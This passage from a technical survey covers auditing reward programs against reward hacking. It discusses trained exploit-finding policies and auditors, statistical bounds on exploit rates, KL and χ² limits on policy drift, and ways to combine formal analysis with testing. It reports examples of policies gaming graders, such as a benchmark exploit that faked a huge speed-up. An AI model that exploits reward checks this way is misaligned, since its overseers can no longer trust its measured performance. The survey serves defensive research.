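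Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the Auditor's continuous checks, since a policy can eventually get around a single repair. Still, the remaining rate is almost five times the rate before training. The Auditor also transferred poorly to new kinds of exploit. Versions trained on flattery or on needlessly long answers were little better than chance at recognising cheating in code.

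A team can still use this method to train a Hacker against a reward program, and the Hacker will follow the reward much as the real policy will. But ordinary code has no internal activations for an Auditor to read, so the team would need another way to recognise exploits, such as a stricter grader.

When the attacker is trained, each test is a whole training run. Independent clean runs bound the fraction of runs in which an exploit takes hold, just as clean tests bound p. Ten clean runs give a 95% upper bound of 26%, and 59 are needed for a bound of 5%. The runs in *SimHack* took about 28 GPU-hours each on average, so 59 would take roughly 1,600. For a large model, the same evidence would take 59 times as much compute as the training it is meant to protect. It would also apply only to runs of the same length that start from the same policy and use the same tasks and settings.

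Using smaller models might reduce the compute needed. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when a model with 4 billion would begin to hack. Its median prediction was off by 11.3%. However, the simulator needs labelled examples of the exploit from earlier runs, so it can predict when a known exploit will spread but cannot predict an unknown one.

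### Limits on how far the policy can move

A team can instead restrict the policy so that the tests from before training stay relevant. The usual tool is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from that of the starting policy, in units called nats. Raising the probability of an exploit from p to α requires a divergence of at least

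α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates this as α ln(α/p) when α is small but still far above p. If 10,000 clean rollouts of the starting policy have put p at no more than 0.0003, the formula gives the highest exploit rate that each limit on the divergence allows.

| KL limit for a whole episode (nats) | Highest possible exploit rate after training |
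|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 8.2 or more | 100% |

A tight limit therefore preserves some of the audit's value but also restricts how much the policy can learn. Teams should check whether their limit applies to each action or to the whole episode, because divergence accumulates. An average of 0.01 nats per action adds up to 10 nats over an episode of 1,000 actions, which is enough to make the exploit certain.

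The consequences are worse if the reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and be no more useful than before. Rewards for program speed could have this problem. In the KernelBench experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the exploit that slowed down the reference program produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. If a policy went from using this exploit in one attempt in a million to one in a thousand, its average reward would rise by about 94, with a divergence of only about 0.007 nats. With the reward capped at 10, the same change would add at most 0.01.

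Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true utility. But the proof assumes that the errors are independent of the true utility, which they say seems false in practice, and that the true utility has no upper limit.

*Correlated Proxies* shows that penalties on actions alone generally cannot guarantee a policy's true reward, however small the change in each action. In its simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalises changes in the policy's visit counts, which cover states as well as actions. It measures these changes with the χ² divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy shifts toward rare states.

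Its main theorem gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations:

(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and g is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The theorem applies only to policies that stay within what the base policy can visit.

Suppose the robot's base policy leaves the floor anywhere from 0 to 99% clean, with uniformly random readings. For the program with `3 * c` and the error-code branch, r is 0.999, which looks excellent. A policy that cleans as before but always triggers the code has g = 9.9 and a χ² of 65,535, which makes the square-root term about 10.0. The lower limit is therefore just below zero, which is correct because the floor is no cleaner than before.

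The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* include four environments with hand-written rewards. The table gives the true reward in each, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
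| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training made every policy much worse than the base policy. Policies trained with the χ² penalty on visits did better than the base policy in all four environments, while the KL penalty on actions gave almost no improvement in the pandemic simulation and none in glucose control. These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, which the experimenters could identify only because they knew the true reward.

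## Combining search and sound analysis in one audit

Training can make a rare input common, but it cannot break a property that holds on every input. An auditor therefore has good reason to prove as much as possible about a reward program and to use search mainly on whatever the proof leaves out. An audit that does both can go as follows:

1. Fix the audit property and the input space.
2. Run a sound analysis, which returns either a proof or a list of alarms.
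3. For each alarm, search for a counterexample among the inputs that could have caused it.
4. Where the search finds nothing, make the analysis more precise and run it again.
5. Test random inputs from the residual set, meaning the inputs for which the analysis still has no proof.
6. Report the proved part, the counterexamples and the residual set separately.

The search in step 3 can confirm an alarm, but only the analysis can clear one. A weak search may therefore waste time or leave a flaw in the residual set, but it can't move a flawed input into the proved part.

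### The robot's two alarms

This example uses the cleaning robot's original program, which still has the error-code branch. The property is that the reward stays under 10 for every c under 0.99 and every sensor reading from 0 to 65,535. The first interval pass raised an alarm on the error-code branch, where the reward is 10, and another on the last line, where the upper bound was 11.88.

The program reaches the error-code branch only when s is 57,005, so a search aimed at that alarm fixes s at that value and varies only c. Its first test, say with c = 0.2, earns 10 and confirms the flaw. A black-box search would have had to find that value of s by chance.

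On the last line, the search finds no counterexample, and the highest reward it finds is 3, at c = 0.5. The auditor therefore refines the analysis by splitting the range of c at 0.5 and analyzing each part separately.

| Range of c | 12c | 1 − c | Ceiling on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 6 | 0.5 to 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 6 to 11.88 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 5.94 |

Both ceilings are under 10, so the alarm was false.

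The programmer now deletes the error-code branch. The auditor has to repeat the analysis because the earlier results were about a different program. This time the only alarm is on the last line, and the same cut clears it. The analysis has now proved the property for all inputs, so the residual set is empty and the auditor has nothing left to sample.

A search is harder to aim when an alarm doesn't point to a particular input. *A Failed Proof Can Yield a Useful Test* (2022) describes Proof2Test, a tool that tries to turn a failed proof into a test, although it does not support every data type and program construct. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method for physical systems that switch between modes, such as a heater that turns on and off. The method computes an over-approximation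 of the states that the system can reach and picks out each sequence of modes that seems to lead to a bad state. An optimiser then tries to join short stretches of motion, one for each mode, into a continuous trajectory. Because the optimiser searches only inside the over-approximation, it usually found counterexamples faster and more consistently than an existing method without those limits.

### Branch and bound

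The highest reward a search has found is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the analysis gives an upper bound. Branch and bound narrows the gap by splitting the input space into pieces and computing an upper bound for each. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a version for neural networks that keeps a list of unsolved pieces and continues until it has verified all of them or found a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes splitting a piece when the analysis raises a false alarm, because an over-approximation is usually tighter on a smaller piece.

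The method can detect a possible false alarm from the margin alone. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes verifiers that compute a guaranteed margin for each piece and split any piece whose margin is negative. For the robot's last line, the guaranteed margin starts at 10 − 11.88 = −1.88 and rises to 4 after one split. Further splits bring the ceiling closer to the highest reward found.

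| Number of pieces | Ceiling from the analysis | Highest reward found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.88 | 3 | 8.88 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 3.375 | 3 | 0.375 |

The second row is enough for the audit property. If the owner wanted to prove that the reward from the last line is always less than 4, four pieces would not be enough. Only the two middle pieces would need to be split again, because the outer two already have upper bounds of 3 and 2.97.

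*A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where there is no gap. Its logic keeps an under-approximation, a set of results that the program can produce, and requires the analysis to describe this set the same way it would describe the full set of results. With intervals, both sets must have the same lowest and highest values.

Suppose the robot's last line is `return 3 * c`. It returns 0 at c = 0 and 2.97 at c = 0.99, and every other result lies between them, so these two results decide whether the line stays under 10. Both are under 10, so the line is correct. If either had broken the limit, the alarm would have been real.

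The logic requires a check at each step that the abstraction loses nothing for the inputs in question. Bruni and colleagues give the example of a program that returns the absolute value of a number, where the only possible inputs are −7 and 7. The result is always 7, but an interval analysis represents the inputs as the whole range from −7 to 7, so it falsely includes 0 as a possible result. In the robot's case, an analysis that computes 12c and 1 − c separately over the full range fails the check when it multiplies them.

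*Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) proposes using this logic to separate real counterexamples from false ones in model checking. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) objects that one of the logic's main rules limits which program states the under-approximation can use, and predicts that this will make most static analyses incomplete and imprecise. An auditor can still use the idea to check a particular piece of code, because if the search and the analysis arrive at the same maximum, neither can improve on it.

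### Refining a model after each false alarm

Splitting the range of c doesn't help if the analysis has discarded information about the robot's history. Model checkers handle this problem with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Microsoft used on Windows drivers. Whenever the checker reports a path that leads to a violation but that the real system cannot follow, it adds enough detail to its coarse model to rule out that path and tries again.

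The robot's sensor breaks after 20 knocks, and each 15-step episode starts with a new sensor. A coarse model might record only whether the sensor is broken, in which case any knock could break it. The checker then reports that a single knock triggers the error code. A more detailed simulation shows that the sensor still works after one knock, so the method separates "exactly 19 knocks" from "fewer than 19". The checker next reports a path with two knocks, the method separates out "exactly 18", and so on. After 15 refinements, the shortest path to a broken sensor takes 16 knocks, which is longer than an episode, so the proof is complete.

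Progress can be this slow in real code too. *SYNERGY* (Gulavani, Henzinger and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a loop that runs 1,000 times before the program reaches a possible error. A tool that relies on refinement alone has to discover 1,000 facts about the loop counter, one at a time, before it finds the error, whereas a test just runs through the loop. The first test used an input of 45 and got through the loop but stopped just before the error. The second used −5 and reached the error.

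Their algorithm, Synergy, uses such tests to decide where to refine. It records the states its tests have reached and maintains an abstraction that covers everything the program could do. When the abstraction contains a path to an error, Synergy follows the path as far as its tests have gone and tries to construct a test that goes one step further. If no such test exists, it splits the abstract state at that point, which removes the impossible step. It can end with a failing test or a proof, but it may also run forever. *Proofs from Tests* (Beckman, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar algorithm, DASH, which limits the computation in each round by refining its abstraction using only the information from failed attempts to generate a test.

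*Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to programs with many functions. It distinguishes "may" information, which covers all executions and can prove a bug is absent, from "must" information, which describes executions that definitely exist and can prove a bug is present. The paper's tool, Smash, stores both kinds of information about each function and reuses them wherever the program calls that function.

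The Smash paper gives the example of a function that returns its input if the input is positive and otherwise calls a complicated hash function. To show that the result can be positive, Smash needs only a positive input and does not have to analyse the hash. This could be useful for graders, which often combine a few simple checks with a parser that is hard to analyse.

Godefroid and colleagues used Smash to check 85 properties on 69 Windows device drivers. It took 44 hours and 9 checks timed out, compared with 117 hours and 61 timeouts for an earlier method. That method also combined may and must information but did not store results for each function, so the comparison doesn't show how much the combination helped. More direct evidence is that, on average, 32% of the stored results Smash used in a proof were must information, and 36% of those it used to find a bug were may information.

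### Passing the unproved part to another tool

Suppose the manufacturer updates the repaired program so that high sensor readings go to a calibration routine:

```
def reward(c, s):
    if s >= 64225:
        return calibrated(c, s)
    if c >= 0.99:
        return 10
    return 12 * c * (1 - c)
```

The routine is compiled code that the auditor's analyser cannot process, so the analysis has to allow for any return value. Many tools would report only that they could not prove the property. That would leave out a useful result, because the analysis of the last line still proves the property for every reading under 64,225.

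*Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) proposed that a model checker should instead return a condition under which the program is correct. Here the condition is that s is under 64,225. For the original program, with the bad error code, the condition would be that s is not 57,005. A second tool can then check only the inputs that violate the condition.

Two tools can prove a program correct in this way even if neither could do so alone. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, one branch of a program counts to a million in a loop and checks the total, and the other multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. An analysis that reasons about logical conditions can prove the first check but cannot handle multiplication of variables. An analysis that tracks exact values can do the multiplication but would have to go through the loop a million times.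 If the first analysis passes on a condition describing what it has proved, the second can complete the proof by checking only the multiplication.

The second tool normally has to be able to process the first tool's condition. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) describes how a "reducer" can remove this requirement by building a new program that contains all the behaviour still to be verified and as little else as possible. Any ordinary verifier can then analyse that program. For the robot, it would contain little more than the call to `calibrated`, and the auditor could give it to an analyser for compiled code. If no such tool succeeds, the inputs left unverified make up the residual set.

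### A bound for the residual set

The residual set here contains 1,311 of the 65,536 readings. If the test distribution draws readings uniformly and c is always under 0.99, a test input falls in the residual set with probability q = 1,311/65,536, or about 0.02.

Let r be the failure rate inside the residual set. The proof guarantees that there are no failures outside it, so the overall failure probability is

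p = q × r + (1 − q) × 0 = qr.

If n independent tests from the residual set all pass, the rule of three gives r ≤ 3/n with 95% confidence. Therefore

p ≤ 3q/n, approximately.

With q = 0.02 and n = 3,000, the bound is 0.00002. Without the analysis, the auditor would need 150,000 clean tests for the same bound, and about 147,000 of them would be on inputs that the analysis can prove safe.

The tests are also more likely to find a narrow flaw. Suppose the calibration routine gives full reward for one bad reading. Three thousand random tests of the residual set have about a 90% chance of including that reading, compared with 4.5% for the same number spread over all readings. Trying each of the 1,311 readings once with a dirty floor would certainly find the flaw, as long as the bad reading earns full reward whatever the value of c.

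*An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (Monniaux) uses the same formula, p = qr, to estimate rare events with fewer trials. A static analysis finds the set that contains those events.

To use the bound, the auditor needs q, or an upper limit on it, under a stated test distribution. The tests must follow that distribution within the residual set, which the auditor can ensure by drawing from the full distribution and discarding inputs outside the set. The usual conditions for a zero-failure bound also apply.

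For the robot, q comes from counting readings. *MCPA* (2019) describes the general version of this calculation, in which the probability of a path through a program is the number of inputs that follow it divided by the total number of possible inputs. It notes that an exact count is intractable in practice for many programs.

An auditor can get the same bound without calculating q. The auditor draws 150,000 inputs from the full test distribution and runs the program only on those in the residual set, which will be about 3,000. The others would pass, because the analysis has proved the property for them. If the 3,000 runs also pass, all 150,000 draws count as passes, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/150,000 = 0.00002. This method requires only a quick way to check whether an input is in the residual set, which for the robot means checking whether s is at least 64,225. For a grader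 that takes ten seconds per run, the method reduces testing time from about 17 days to just over eight hours.

A change in the policy can still invalidate the bound. If training leads the robot to produce high readings in every episode, q rises from 0.02 to 1. The failure probability is then at most 3/3,000, or 0.001, if the mix of inputs inside the residual set stays the same. But training may well change that mix too, and then the tests support no bound. The proof for readings under 64,225 still holds.

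Monniaux's method also doesn't have to assume a distribution for every input. It samples the inputs that follow a known distribution and uses a sound analysis to cover those that could take any value in a range. In one example, a program starts with a whole number from 0 to 2 and adds five coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. The goal is to bound the probability that the total can be under 3 if an opponent chooses the starting number. The method samples the five flips 10,000 times and analyses all the starting numbers together each time. It gives an upper bound of 0.509 with 99% confidence, and the true probability is 0.5.

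An auditor of the robot could use this method if the sensor reading s came from electrical noise with a known distribution and the policy controlled only c. Each test would draw a value of s and analyse every c below 0.99 at once, so the bound would hold however training changed the robot's cleaning. If the robot can affect s by knocking the sensor, the auditor has to assume the worst case for s too, which leaves nothing to sample.

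### Using samples to choose what to analyse

In the procedure so far, the analysis comes first and random tests cover what remains. *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, describes a method that alternates between the two. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions an input must meet to follow each path. The method samples some paths, counts exactly how many inputs follow each one, and removes those inputs before the next round.

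They illustrate this with a program that fails on one input in a billion. Suppose the first round samples only the most common path, which accounts for 949 million inputs, and the next round samples one that accounts for 50 million. Removing both paths leaves a million inputs, including the one that fails. The chance of sampling from that last million rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 51 and then to certainty. Sampling without removing paths had not found the failure after 20,000 samples.

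The final estimate combines the exact result for the removed inputs with a statistical estimate for the rest, weighted by the size of each part. The statistical part can still be wrong. In a simulation of a robot crossing a windy grid, the true probability of success was about 0.0041. After 100 samples that all failed, the method incorrectly put this probability below 0.0031. With 1,000 samples per round, its result was correct.

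Whether the combination saves time depends on the program. For a NASA component that decides when to abort a launch, the first round removed over 99.8% of the inputs. With 100 samples per round, the method took 42 seconds, compared with 317 seconds for sampling alone at the same target accuracy. With 1,000 samples per round, it took 541 seconds. On a sorting program with 5,040 equally likely paths, where no small group of paths covers most of the inputs, it took about half an hour, while sampling alone took five minutes and an exact analysis of every path took 16 minutes.

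### When a clean search discards part of the program

Some tools that combine analysis and search dismiss a warning from the analysis when the search finds no violation. Rampo (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2024) looks for flaws in control software that could cause physical harm. A control program with three paths that runs ten times can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of paths. To avoid checking each one, Rampo calculates the range of control signals that each path can produce and groups many sequences together. A falsifier then looks for signals within the group's range that would make the physical system violate its safety requirement. If it finds any, Rampo examines smaller groups; otherwise, Rampo discards the group.

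The ranges are a sound over-approximation, since they include every signal that the software can send. If the search were complete, Rampo could safely discard any group in which it found no violation. But the falsifier relies on random optimisation and can miss violations, so Rampo is incomplete too, as Tsujio and colleagues acknowledge. A miss becomes more likely when a flaw takes several searches to find. For example, if a flaw takes three successful searches in a row, and each search independently has a 90% chance of finding a violation when there is one, Rampo will find the flaw only about 73% of the time.

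Rampo is still a good way to find flaws. On a simulated drone, it found 14 flaws with a limit of 50 searches, while 50 runs of the falsifier alone found 9. In another experiment, it found as many flaws as a brute-force search, 3 to 98 times faster. But the brute-force search used the same falsifier, so neither comparison shows how many flaws both methods missed.

The method of Bogomolov and colleagues has a similar weakness. They state that if no solution closes all the gaps between the stretches of motion, there is no counterexample on that sequence of modes. This is correct if their optimiser finds the global minimum, but it could stop at a local one. They word the final result more carefully, as the tool reports only that it has found no counterexample up to a certain depth.

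An auditor can benefit from such tools without treating a clean search as proof. When a search of a group finds nothing, the auditor adds the group to the residual set instead of discarding it.

### Costs and alarms that never clear

Splitting takes little computation for the robot because only c matters on the last line. But with ten inputs, cutting each range into 16 parts gives about 1.1 trillion pieces. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the tree of subproblems in branch and bound grows exponentially, so verifiers depend heavily on heuristics to limit it. Better heuristics help, but not enough to offset this growth. The method in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* cut average verification time by 17% to 30%, while splitting every piece once more can double the work.

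Some alarms remain however long the analysis runs. Suppose we want to check that the robot's last line never gives a reward above 3, which is true in exact arithmetic. For a piece of width w with one end at 0.5, the analysis computes an upper bound of 3 + 6w, so some piece will always raise an alarm. With pieces of width 1/1,024, 46 of them still do, covering about 4.5% of the range. The search can't resolve these alarms either, because there is no counterexample to find.

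Another method may succeed where more splitting does not. If the line is rewritten as 3 − 12(c − 0.5)², a single cut at 0.5 is enough for a proof, and a solver could prove the original line without the rewrite. But there is no general solution. Bruni and colleagues cite a proof that for every non-trivial abstraction there is some program on which any sound analysis raises a false alarm. The auditor therefore needs to set a time limit for each alarm and move the unresolved inputs to the residual set when it expires.

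### What the audit report should record

A reader should be able to tell from the report which inputs the auditor has proved safe, which the auditor has only tested, and how. For the robot with the calibration routine, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The reward is under 10 whenever c is under 0.99 |
| Input space | c from 0 up to 0.99, with whole-number readings from 0 to 65,535 |
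| Program | The version with the calibration routine, with exact versions of all libraries |
| Proved | All readings under 64,225, by interval analysis with a cut at c = 0.5 |
| Code left unanalysed | The compiled calibration routine |
| Counterexamples | None in this version; a reading of 57,005 in the original |
| Residual set | Readings of 64,225 and above, or 2% of inputs if readings are uniform |
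| Random tests | 3,000 from the residual set, all clean; failure probability at most 0.00002 overall and 0.001 within the set, with 95% confidence |
| Guided search | A script that tried each of the 1,311 readings once with an untouched floor, without access to the routine's source; no counterexample |
| Outside the audit | Whether c matches the real floor, and which readings a trained policy will cause |

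The entry for the guided search should name the searcher and state its budget and what information it had, because all of these affect the search's power to detect flaws. If the searcher is a language model, the entry should give the exact model, the prompt, the number of attempts and whether the model could read the reward function's source code. The report should also include every search the team ran, not just those that found no flaws, and any results on planted flaws.

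The entry for the proof should also list the analyser's assumptions. Beyer and colleagues cite two well-known tools, SLAM and BLAST, which silently assumed that whole numbers in a program never become too large for the computer to store. The settings can matter as much as the choice of tool. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks that a generated C program matches its specification. By default, a proof fails if the tool detects any undefined behaviour in the C code, such as an operation on an input for which it has no defined result. Another setting accepts such an operation if the same one occurs in the specification.

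CopilotVerifier's standard output gives the number of statements it had to prove, but not what each one means or which part of the program it came from. According to the paper, those details are vital when the proof is evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. An auditor of a reward program should record these details too, along with each alarm and the reason for clearing it.

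A detailed report also reduces the work in the next audit. Beyer and colleagues suggest giving the old condition to the verifier after a small change to the program, so that it can skip the parts it has already checked. The auditor first has to check that the change does not affect those parts. For example, if the manufacturer replaces only the calibration routine, the proof for readings under 64,225 still holds, but the auditor has to repeat the 3,000 random tests and the guided search.
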